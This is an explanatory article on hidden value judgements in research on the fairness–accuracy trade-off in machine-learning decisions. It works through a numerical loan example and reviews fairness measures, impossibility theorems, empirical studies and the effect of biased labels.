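# Hidden value judgements in research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in machine learning

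## How accuracy and fairness are measured and set against each other

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whom a court releases before trial or which job applicants a company interviews. These decisions draw on a computer model that uses records of past cases to predict something about each person. The model can make more errors, or more harmful ones, for one racial group or sex than for another. Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical measures of fairness between groups, along with methods for improving a model's results on them. In experiments, these methods often reduce accuracy, so much of the literature treats fairness and accuracy as competing goals and looks for the best compromise. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026),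 for example, refers to "an inherent fairness-accuracy tradeoff" and estimates the best compromise that any model could reach on given data.

To calculate a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, someone first has to decide what counts as a correct decision, which errors matter and what equality between groups means. These choices are partly value judgements. If they are wrong, a correct calculation can still lead to an unfair recommendation.

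### Labels, training and accuracy

Most models in this literature are binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. For example, a lender might train one on records of past borrowers. Each record holds features of the person (income, debts, years in the present job) and a label, the recorded outcome the model must predict, which is either "repaid" or "defaulted". During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels. A loss function, a formula for how bad each kind of error is, determines which adjustments count as improvements.

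A model can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new people, so developers hold back some labelled records and test the finished model on those. Accuracy is the share of held-out records for which the model's output matches the label. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) writes this as Acc = P(Ŷ = Y), where Ŷ is the output and Y is the label. Many classifiers first produce a score, which is an estimated probability of the outcome, and the lender then approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

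Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and a model sorts them into three score bands. Assume that every applicant's repayment label is known and, for now, that it is correct.

| | High band | Middle band | Low band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay, in both groups | 90% | 60% | 20% | |
| Group A applicants | 400 | 240 | 160 | 800 |
| Group A applicants who repay | 360 | 144 | 32 | 536 |
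| Group B applicants | 50 | 70 | 80 | 200 |
| Group B applicants who repay | 45 | 42 | 16 | 103 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, is 67% in group A and 51.5% in group B. The difference comes entirely from how the groups are spread across the bands, because within each band applicants from A and B are equally likely to repay.

The lender is right most often if it approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which here means the top two bands. Its decision is then correct for 783 applicants, of whom 591 receive a loan and repay it and 192 are refused and would have defaulted, so its accuracy is 78.3%. The lender makes 217 mistakes, approving 169 applicants who default (false positives) and refusing 48 who would have repaid (false negatives). No rule based only on the bands makes fewer mistakes. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the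 Bayes error, and Sharma and colleagues extend it to the case where a fairness requirement also applies.

### Measures of fairness between groups

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The lender approves 640 of the 800 applicants in A (80%) and 120 of the 200 in B (60%), so it misses parity by 20 percentage points. This measure does not use the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could therefore satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate.

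They proposed two measures that do use the label. Equal opportunity requires that people who merit a favourable decision according to the label receive one at the same rate in each group. In lending, people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The lender fails this measure because it approves 94.0% of the repayers in A (504 of 536) and 84.5% of those in B (87 of 103). Equalized odds is stricter and requires equal false positive rates as well as equal false negative rates. The lender also fails on false positives, since it approves 51.5% of the people who would default in A and 34.0% in B.

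Calibration within groups applies to the score rather than the decision. It requires a given score to correspond to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group, so that among people scored at 60%, the outcome occurs for 60% of each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to group. The scores in the loan example are calibrated by construction, so the lender meets this standard even though its single rule fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

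A similar public dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. As Green (2022) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, they found that among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled "high risk". (A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending it gets the applicant a loan.) Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and several academics replied that a high-risk label implied about the same probability of reoffending for both races. Both sides' figures were correct, but they were applying different measures.

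Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the clash is general. They took calibration within groups together with two balance conditions: people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those special cases. (In the loan example repayers average a score of 0.78 in A and 0.67 in B.) Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result for yes-or-no predictions from an identity that holds in any group:

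FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, an imperfect predictor cannot give them both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These theorems describe a conflict between measures of fairness. They do not settle whether a model must lose accuracy to become fairer by one chosen measure. A measure must still be chosen, which is why *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) calls algorithmic fairness a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one.

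### Two ways to write the compromise

With a measure of each quantity in hand, researchers turn the search for a compromise into an optimisation problem. One way is to set a limit on unfairness and look for the most accurate model within it:

maximise Acc(f) subject to gap(f) ≤ δ

Here f is the model, the gap is the size of the difference between groups on the chosen measure, and δ is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. Setting δ to zero requires exact equality. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used this form for decisions about whom to detain before trial, but replaced accuracy with public safety, net of the costs of detention. Expressing fairness as a limit suits legal rules. Sakata and Fukuchi imagine a company that has to move to a stricter δ when official guidelines change.

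The other way is to attach a price to unfairness and add it to the loss:

minimise loss(f) + λ × unfairness(f)

The weight λ sets how much accuracy is given up for a gain in fairness. When it is zero, fairness has no influence on training. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, raised λ step by step on six datasets covering income, crime, credit default, law school and sentencing. With their measures, a large enough λ produces a model that gives everyone the same prediction, which they describe as "perfectly fair but trivial". *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes the weight as the designer's preference between fairness and the accuracy achieved for each group. The two forms are closely related. Under the conditions set out by Sharma and colleagues, every model that gives the best accuracy for its level of fairness also solves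 the penalty problem for some value of λ.

A chart can show every possible model as a point, with accuracy on the vertical axis and fairness increasing to the right. For most models, some other model does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The remaining models form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier. It falls from the most accurate model at the upper left to the most accurate perfectly fair model at the lower right. No model lies beyond the curve, and a developer whose model falls short of it can improve on one measure without losing on the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from the most accurate model to a fairer one the cost of fairness. Berk and colleagues use a similar quantity, the "Price of Fairness", to compare datasets.

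### The loan example on the curve

Suppose the lender wants demographic parity. It keeps approving the top two bands and also approves 40 of the 80 low-band applicants in group B, which brings B's approval rate to 80%, the same as A's. Of those 40 people, 8 repay and 32 default. Approving them therefore corrects 8 decisions and introduces 32 new errors, so fairness appears to lower accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, from 78.3% to 75.9%.

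| | Approve the top two bands | Also approve 40 low-band applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 80% and 60% | 80% and 80% |
| Repayers approved in A and B | 94.0% and 84.5% | 94.0% and 92.2% |
| Defaulters approved in A and B | 51.5% and 34.0% | 51.5% and 67.0% |

No other rule based on the bands reaches parity with a smaller loss of accuracy. Narrowing the gap by one point means approving two more applicants in B's low band, for a net loss of 1.2 correct decisions. Refusing middle-band applicants in A instead would lose 1.6 correct decisions per point. Because the smallest loss per point is constant, the curve is a straight line between the two rules. A lender who limits the gap to 10 points approves 20 low-band applicants from B and gets 77.1% accuracy.

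With the error rate as the loss and the approval gap as the unfairness, the best choice under the penalty form switches from the original rule to full parity when λ rises above 0.12. Choosing λ means deciding how many wrong decisions it is worth making to narrow the gap, and 0.12 corresponds to 1.2 wrong decisions per thousand applicants for each percentage point. The general solution for demographic parity that Sharma and colleagues use gives the same number. It starts from a cut-off of ½ for everyone, raises it by λ/(2π) for the group with more approvals and lowers it by λ/(2π) for the other, where π is the group's share of the population. With λ at 0.12, the cut-off for A rises to 0.575, still just below the middle band's 60% repayment rate, and the cut-off for B drops to 0.20, exactly the low band's repayment rate. Wilms and Heitz prove that for a broad class of group fairness measures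 the whole frontier consists of group-specific threshold rules like these, whatever algorithm produces them.

The loss from imposing fairness depends heavily on which measure of fairness the designer picks. Hardt and colleagues calculated this loss for 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender who makes money on borrowers with less than an 18% chance of default. With separate cut-offs for four racial groups, the lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The people, scores and lender were the same in each case, so the differences in profit came from the definition of fairness alone.

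### Mathematical and normative assumptions

Calculations like these rest on two kinds of assumptions. A mathematical assumption is a premise about the objects in the calculation that a proof needs. For instance, Sharma and colleagues assume that within each group the probabilities of the outcome vary smoothly, with no large group of people sharing a single value. The loan example breaks that assumption because 80 applicants in B share the score 20%. No cut-off admits exactly 40 of them, so the lender would have to draw lots.

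A normative assumption is a premise about what is good, fair or permissible. The loan calculation contains several, including that fairness requires equal approval rates and that refusing someone who would have repaid is exactly as bad as approving someone who defaults. No further data about the applicants could show either premise to be true or false, and someone who rejects them can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the recommendation. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, points out that machine-learning researchers routinely state their mathematical assumptions, knowing that these limit the problems to which a method applies. Cooper argues that normative assumptions limit a method's use in the same way but get far less attention.

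In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) identify four assumptions that trade-off researchers often leave unstated. The first is that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, as when Berk and colleagues write that demanding fairness "will always come at a cost of reduced predictive accuracy". The second is that strict mathematical equality between groups is an adequate model of fairness. The third is that one can measure how accurate and how fair a decision is without considering the history behind it. The fourth is that collecting more data about disadvantaged people is a reasonable and harmless remedy, which some researchers recommend where the trade-off looks severe. Such assumptions can lead to what Cooper and Abrams call "emergent unfairness", which is unfairness that a fairness method's own assumptions produce even while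 its chosen measure improves. Cooper and Abrams identified the four assumptions by interpreting papers, including one by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and they do not count how many papers make each one.

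## Whether fairness and accuracy must conflict

A researcher who calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy inherent may mean one of three things. The first is a theorem that adding a fairness requirement to an optimisation problem cannot raise the highest accuracy the problem allows. This is true and can be proved in two lines. The second is a claim that the models in use already lie on the trade-off curve, so any gain in fairness must reduce accuracy. This does not follow from the theorem, and researchers who checked it have found it false in several cases. The third is a way of framing research, in which the researcher plots fairness against accuracy and asks only how much of one to give up for the other. This framing leaves out the cases in which both rise together.

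### What the theorem proves

Let H be the set of models a developer could choose, and let F be the models in H that meet some fairness requirement.

1. Every model in F is also in H.
2. So the highest accuracy in F cannot exceed the highest accuracy in H.

The proof holds for any requirement placed on a model, whether or not it concerns fairness. The same two lines show that forcing a model to use an even number of features cannot raise its maximum accuracy. The loss from imposing fairness requirements that Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated for pretrial detention is a result of this kind.

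The theorem holds only if the objective, the data and the set of available models stay fixed. A developer who obtains a new feature, or scores the model against better labels, is solving a different problem, and the theorem does not establish whether the maximum accuracy is higher or lower there. It also proves only that a fairness requirement cannot raise maximum accuracy, not that it must lower it. If one of the most accurate models already meets the requirement, imposing it does not reduce accuracy. In the loan example, requiring calibration within groups leaves accuracy unchanged because the lender's scores are already calibrated within groups. Requiring demographic parity lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points because the single most accurate rule violates it.

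The theorem alone is therefore not enough to support claims of an inherent trade-off. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) lists four assumptions behind such claims. The paper discusses utility, meaning a business goal such as profit, but the same points apply to accuracy.

The first assumption is that the utility function is strictly convex. In a minimisation problem, this means the function is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so there is a single best model. Without this assumption, several models can tie for best and differ in fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on predicting people's occupations from their online biographies, in which removing explicit gender words narrowed the gap between men and women without changing overall accuracy.

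The second assumption is that there is no sampling bias. If one group is underrepresented in the training data, the model that performs best on that data may be less accurate for that group, which can lead to many errors when the model is used on the real population.

The third is that the quantity being optimised is the one the organisation cares about, measured without error. A bank that underestimates women's likelihood of repaying treats women unfairly and also misses profitable loans, so correcting the estimate helps both sides. (Biased labels, a large part of this problem, are the subject of the next section.)

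The fourth assumption is that there are no feedback loops, meaning that current decisions do not affect future utility. An unfair model can discourage people from investing in their qualifications or damage a firm's reputation, and a calculation based on a single period leaves out both effects.

Requiring a model to be fair cannot raise its accuracy above that of the best model on the recorded data. Strict convexity means there is only one best model, so if that model is unfair, requiring fairness must lower accuracy. If any of the other three assumptions fails, the theorem still holds for the recorded data, but the best model on those data may not be the best model in use.

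De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that real conflicts occur, and they borrow a distinction between two kinds of injustice from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Some injustices lead to errors about people in the data or the model, as with the bank's estimate of women. Correcting these errors can improve both fairness and utility, although a conflict may remain if the model is too simple to fit both groups or if the available features predict little about one of them. Other injustices produce facts that the data record correctly, such as a lower income that results from pay discrimination. Amazon once used the concentration of its Prime members to decide which parts of US cities would get free same-day delivery, which excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat Amazon's estimates of customer numbers as accurate. More accurate estimates would not have removed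 the disparity, so the company could provide equal service only by doing somewhat worse on its measured goal.

### Whether real systems lie on the curve

Suppose a cautious lender approves only the high band, which leaves it below the trade-off curve. Its accuracy is 72.1%, and it approves 50% of applicants in A and 25% in B. If it also approves the middle band, accuracy rises to 78.3% and the gap in approval rates narrows from 25 points to 20. The gap in approval rates among repayers narrows too, from 23.5 points to 9.6. But the gap in false positive rates widens from 10 points to 17.5, so whether fairness improves depends on the measure. These results don't violate the theorem, because the lender started below 78.3% accuracy and no rule that meets a fairness requirement exceeds that figure.

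Limited data alone are enough to keep a trained model off the curve. The curve shows what is possible with knowledge of the whole population, but a developer has only a sample. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney study this problem for a linear model that uses one formula for two groups. They measure accuracy by each group's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and unfairness by the difference between the two groups' errors. The designer picks a target model by deciding how much weight each group's error gets. Any model estimated from a sample then has a weighted error at least as high as the target model's.

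Part of this excess comes from uncertainty about how features relate to outcomes in each group. Having to estimate how the features are distributed as well adds a further error, which grows with the square of the difference between the groups' true formulas. Larger samples shrink both parts. If the groups are very different, the bounds favour sampling them about equally, even when the designer gives one group more weight.

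The excess error can also fall unevenly on the two groups. Sampling error typically raises one group's error and lowers the other's by amounts that cancel in the weighted total. In large samples, these shifts shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, while the total excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, so the split of errors between the groups can change much more than the total. In simulations, the estimated models ended up at different points from those the designer had chosen, with extreme weights pulled towards the middle. A developer who chooses a compromise from an estimated curve may therefore implement a different one.

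How much fairness costs in practice is a separate matter, and an early answer came from public policy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four programmes that could not help everyone in need:

- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
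- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 multi-unit properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in San Salvador most likely to drop out, among roughly 300,000 a year.
- An imagined scheme would help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding goal, using public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

In each case a model ranked people, properties or projects by risk, and the programme selected those at the top of the list. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the outcome. They measured fairness by comparing recall across groups. Recall is the share of cases in need that the programme reached, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same in each group. To equalise recall, they used one period's data to set a separate cut-off for each group, kept the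 total number of selected cases fixed, and tested the cut-offs on data from a later period.

Before the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail programme, and the disparity among students reached 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities, while precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84), but high p-values from a handful of test periods cannot show that the adjustment had no effect on precision. The size of the changes is better evidence that the conflict was minor, because a loss of under one point is small compared with a 50% disparity in who gets help.

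Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity explains the result. When a programme can reach only a few people, nearly everyone close to the cut-off is likely to be in need, so replacing someone from one group with someone from the other barely reduces accuracy. The same is true in the loan example if the lender has money for only 100 loans. It can give them all to high-band applicants, 90% of whom repay, however it divides them between the groups. Drawing lots would give about 89 loans to A and 11 to B, reaching 14.9% of A's repayers and 9.7% of B's. Giving 84 to A and 16 to B would reach about 14% of each, and an 80–20 split would achieve demographic parity. In both cases, 90% of borrowers would still repay. The original lender lost accuracy by achieving parity because it had already approved everyone in the top two bands and had to start approving applicants with a 20% chance of repaying.

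Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness to reduce accuracy more where resources are plentiful, or where the features predict much less about one group than about the other. They tested one measure of fairness in programmes that provide help, so their results are counterexamples to the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but they are not evidence that fairness can usually be achieved without losing accuracy.

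### How accuracy and fairness can rise together

Charts of the trade-off usually plot accuracy against a fairness measure, but *Algorithm Design* (2021), by Liang, Lu and colleagues, plots one group's error against the other's. A model is on the paper's frontier if no other model reduces either group's error or the gap between them without increasing another of the three. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model, the frontier runs from one group's best model to the other's. Moving along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's, so the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy is a trade-off between accuracy for one group and accuracy for the other. If one group has a higher error than the other even under its own best model, the frontier has an extra stretch on which the gap narrows while both groups' errors rise.

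Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and argue that fairness and accuracy are best seen as complements when the outcome is binary. Their result covers scores that are globally calibrated. This means that among all the people with a given score, both groups taken together, the outcome occurs at the rate the score states. It does not require calibration within each group. For such scores, they prove that

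miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

Here Y is the outcome, G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and MSE is the score's mean squared error.

- **Miscalibration** compares people with the same score. At each score, take the rate of the outcome in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, then add up these differences with weights.
- **Imbalance** compares people with the same outcome. Among those who have the outcome, take group 1's average score minus group 0's, do the same among those who do not, and add the two with weights.
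- **The weights** are larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. A score that only one group receives has a weight of zero.
- **The bracket** is the difference in group prevalence: group 1's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of those who do not. It is zero when base rates are equal.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The proof splits the covariance between outcome and group in two stages. Z is the score and D is the bracket.

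1. Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G), because global calibration makes the average outcome at each score equal to the score.
2. Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + D × Var(Z), because Y has only two values and calibration makes Cov(Z, Y) equal to Var(Z).
3. Cov(Y, G) = D × Var(Y), again because Y has only two values.

Combining these gives miscalibration + imbalance = D × [Var(Y) − Var(Z)]. For a calibrated score, the difference between the two variances is the mean squared error. The impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because if every fairness gap is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so either prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

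In the loan example, group A makes up 83.9% of the people who repay and 73.1% of those who default, so the bracket is 0.1075 whatever score the lender uses. The table compares the three-band score with one that gives every applicant the overall repayment rate and one based on a hypothetical record that reveals who in group A will repay but contains no new information about group B.

| Score | Mean squared error | Average score of repayers, A minus B | Average score of defaulters, A minus B | Repayment rate at the same score, A minus B | Budget |
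|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 0.153 | +0.11 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.0165 |
| 0.639 for everyone | 0.231 | 0 | 0 | +0.155 | 0.0248 |
| Certainty about A, bands for B | 0.034 | +0.33 | −0.35 | No shared scores | 0.0037 |

The first two rows show why Elzayn and Goldin call fairness and accuracy complements. Giving everyone the same score removes all imbalance and is perfectly fair by Berk and colleagues' measures. But it is less accurate, so the budget grows by half, and all of it is now miscalibration, because applicants from A and B have the same score although A's applicants repay far more often. A method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another, while one that lowers accuracy also increases the total.

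The same comparison shows how a particular fairness measure can conflict with accuracy, since a designer who cares only about imbalance would choose the less accurate constant score. Demographic parity does not appear in the identity. Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for yes-or-no decisions. Under that version, the lender's move to equal approval rates raises the budget from 0.0183 to 0.0196. The share of approved applicants who repay falls from 72.5% to 59.4% in B and stays at 78.8% in A.

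The last row of the table shows why the word "complements" can mislead. The identity is signed, so unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other. If the lender were certain about A, its accuracy would rise from 78.3% to 95.1% and the budget would fall by more than three quarters. Yet the score gap among repayers would triple, the gap among defaulters would more than triple and change direction, and all 49 remaining errors would fall on group B. Greater accuracy is therefore guaranteed to shrink only the net total, not each gap. Elzayn and Goldin present the offsets as a mathematical consequence of global calibration and take no position on whether they are ethically acceptable. They note that a regulator could instead target the largest gap or the sum of the gaps regardless of sign.

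Their experiments on COMPAS data agree with the algebra. As they gave four kinds of model more features, both error and total unfairness fell. When they applied methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the budget grew. Their results assume a single division into two groups and global calibration, which can fail when the population changes.

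The link between fairness and accuracy is also weaker when the outcome is a quantity, such as a house price, rather than a yes or no. The budget then depends on whether errors are concentrated at the outcome levels where one group is common, and a more accurate model can have a larger budget. In special cases, an imperfect score can satisfy calibration and balance exactly while the groups' average outcomes differ. So for these outcomes, researchers have to test whether fairness and accuracy rise together.

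### Property taxes

American counties tax homes in proportion to an official assessment of their market value. The assessments tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value. A major cause is poor data. An assessor who cannot see inside a house and knows little about its location produces estimates that tend towards the local average. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of US counties to test whether better predictions make the tax fairer.

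They define fairness as a proportional tax. One of their measures is the slope relating the ratio of assessment to sale price, in logarithms, to the log of the sale price. A slope of zero means that every owner pays the same share, and a negative slope means that owners of cheaper homes pay more. For this measure they derive a formula for the effect of replacing an old model with a new one:

Fairness(new) − Fairness(old) = ½ × {[Var(new) − Var(old)] + [Bias(old)² − Bias(new)²] − [MSE(new) − MSE(old)]}

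Var is the variance of a model's predictions, Bias is the difference between its average prediction and the average price, and all prices are in logs. The exact formula also divides the right-hand side by the variance of log prices, which is the same for both models. If the two models have equal bias, the more accurate one is less fair only when the variance of its predictions drops by more than its mean squared error does.

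Making property tax assessments more accurate can make the tax less fair. Owners of expensive homes are more likely to appeal against their assessments, and a successful appeal usually lowers the assessed value. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth of sale prices appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023. These appeals raise accuracy by correcting real errors, but errors on cheaper homes remain.

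Smith and colleagues built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three features of the property and one with up to twelve more. Adding the extra features changed both accuracy and fairness by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. A second experiment started from the counties' existing assessments and added Census data about each neighbourhood, such as income, age and education but not race. It covered 1,619 counties in states that do not cap increases in assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved and the other worsened.

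These gains are consistent with the theorem, because new features enlarge the set of available models, but they contradict the claim that real systems lie on the curve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, and the offices that did not most often said they believed current methods work at least as well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines lie below the frontier and that trade-offs may become common as assessors approach it. The percentages exclude the many counties where at least one measure did not change significantly.

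The near-perfect agreement is also partly due to how fairness is defined. Suppose a model's predictions of log price are calibrated, so that homes it values at a given figure sell for that figure on average. The variance of its predictions then equals the variance of log prices minus the mean squared error, and the slope that measures fairness becomes −MSE / Var(log price). For a calibrated model, this measure of fairness is therefore the mean squared error on a different scale, and the two cannot conflict. Real models are only roughly calibrated, though any sensible method of predicting prices will come close. Smith and colleagues also found similar results with other measures.

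The study is therefore strong evidence that counties can make property taxes more proportional by predicting prices better. It provides much less evidence about other ideas of fairness, such as equal error rates across racial groups or a tax based on what owners can afford. Because it uses sale prices as the true values of homes, any racial bias in those prices carries over into its results.

### The assumption in current research

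Some researchers still assume that fairness and accuracy must conflict. In *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026) modify naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent of one another within each class. Their version mixes probabilities estimated for each group with probabilities estimated for everyone, then sets a separate cut-off for each group. They call the trade-off "unavoidable" and propose the equation F × A = K, where F is fairness, A is accuracy and K is a constant for each dataset, but they do not derive or test it. If the equation were true, every gain in fairness on a dataset would require a proportional loss of accuracy.

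Their own results allow a test. Their fairness score equals 1 when several gaps between groups are all at their ideal values. The last column shows this score multiplied by accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard model → modified | Fairness score, standard → modified | Product, standard → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.670 → 0.714 | 0.776 → 0.909 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| ProPublica (reoffending) | 0.890 → 0.823 | 0.556 → 0.812 | 0.49 → 0.67 |
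| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.631 → 0.635 | 0.919 → 0.979 | 0.58 → 0.62 |

The product of accuracy and the fairness score is not constant on any of the three datasets. On two of them, the two rise together, though accuracy rises only slightly on Framingham. The ProPublica data show a trade-off, but it is far from proportional, as the fairness score rises by 46% while accuracy falls by 8%.

Whether fairness improves also depends on how it is measured. On the Adult data, Arthur and colleagues made the model predict a high income for men and women at exactly the same rate. But the gap in equal opportunity, which compares only men and women who actually have high incomes, grew from 3 percentage points to 22. A single fairness score does not show that change, and neither does a chart of that score against accuracy.

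## What accuracy measures when the records are biased

In the loan example so far, every applicant's repayment label has been correct. Real records contain errors, and researchers usually have nothing else to score a model against. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a change to the model can make it right about more people while its measured accuracy falls. Researchers may then conclude that making the model fairer made it less accurate.

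### Labels, true outcomes and what matters

Label bias is a gap between recorded and true outcomes that differs in size or direction between groups. Suppose one branch of a lender records a default after a single missed payment, while the other branches wait for three. Some of the first branch's customers go on to repay in full, but the records still list them as defaulters. The lender could correct these labels by checking what customers paid.

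Predicting arrests as a proxy for crime causes a different problem. Police records of arrests may be perfectly accurate, but an arrest is not the same thing as a crime. Checking the records more carefully would not help someone who wants to predict crime, because the error is in choosing to predict arrests instead.

Outcomes can also be missing. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. If it has refused many good borrowers from group B, its records contain too few successful loans to B, even if every label in them is correct.

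Wrong labels and missing outcomes are easy to confuse. Cooper and Abrams illustrate label bias with redlining, American lenders' practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. They describe qualified Black applicants whom lenders marked as likely defaulters, so that a model trained on the data repeats the mistake. But a refusal is not a recorded default, and it becomes a wrong label only if a developer trains the model on past lending decisions or enters refused applicants as defaulters. If the developer uses only completed loans, the refused applicants' outcomes are missing, and relabelling cannot supply them.

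### The loan example with biased records

Suppose the lender wrongly recorded 14 of the 42 repayers in group B's middle band as defaulters and labelled everyone else correctly. The records now show that 28 of the band's 70 applicants repaid, a rate of 40% instead of the true 60%. The rule with the highest recorded accuracy therefore refuses B's middle band and still approves A's.

| | Refuse B's middle band | Approve B's middle band |
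|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the records | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy against true outcomes | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 80% and 25% | 80% and 60% |
| Recorded repayers approved in A and B | 94.0% and 50.6% | 94.0% and 82.0% |
| True repayers approved in A and B | 94.0% and 43.7% | 94.0% and 84.5% |

Approving the band narrows the gap in approval rates from 55 percentage points to 20. Accuracy appears to fall by 1.4 points when measured against the records, but it actually rises by 1.4 points.

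The wrong labels also distort equal opportunity, a fairness measure that relies on the same labels as accuracy. If the lender refuses the band, the true gap in approval rates among repayers is about 50 points, but the gap in the records is about 43, because 14 of the people whom the lender wrongly refused are not recorded as repayers.

The damage here occurs only if the model can tell the groups apart. A model that used only the bands would pool all 310 middle-band applicants. In the records, 55% of them repaid, so the model would keep approving everyone in the band. But real models can often infer a person's group from other features, such as their neighbourhood.

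### Fairness against past unfairness

Cooper and Abrams use label bias to challenge the whole idea of a trade-off. Their argument has four steps:

1. Trade-off research usually measures accuracy as agreement with recorded labels.
2. Past discrimination has made some labels wrong, particularly for the groups that fairness methods are meant to help.
3. When a label is wrong, the correct decision counts as an error.
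4. Measured accuracy therefore depends on past unfairness, so the trade-off sets fairness against unfairness, which is "tautological".

The first step describes common practice accurately. The second is a factual claim that may be true in one field and false in another, so it needs evidence each time it is used. The third follows from the first two, and the loan example is an instance of it.

The fourth step is too strong. If some labels are wrong, part of the measured trade-off may come from past unfairness, but the trade-off would be tautological only if all of it did. Suppose the lender starts by refusing B's middle band and then moves to full demographic parity, which means approving that band and 40 low-band applicants in B. Measured accuracy falls by 3.8 points, from 78.3% to 74.5%. Wrong labels account for the 1.4 points lost by approving the middle band. The other 2.4 points are the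 same real loss as in the original example. True accuracy falls by 1 point, from 76.9% to 75.9%, so correcting the labels reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

Label bias can also hide a conflict between fairness and accuracy. If the lender had recorded some of B's defaulters as repayers, equal approval rates would reduce accuracy more on the corrected records than on the original ones. Knowing that the records contain errors is therefore not enough to tell whether the measured loss of accuracy is too high or too low.

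Cooper and Abrams have a stronger argument when they accuse researchers of inconsistency. Papers often justify a fairness method by pointing to biased data, then use the same data to calculate how much accuracy the method loses. Cooper and Abrams credit Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, with noticing this "modeling-evaluating dualism". A researcher who thinks the labels are too biased to train on needs a reason to trust them for measuring accuracy.

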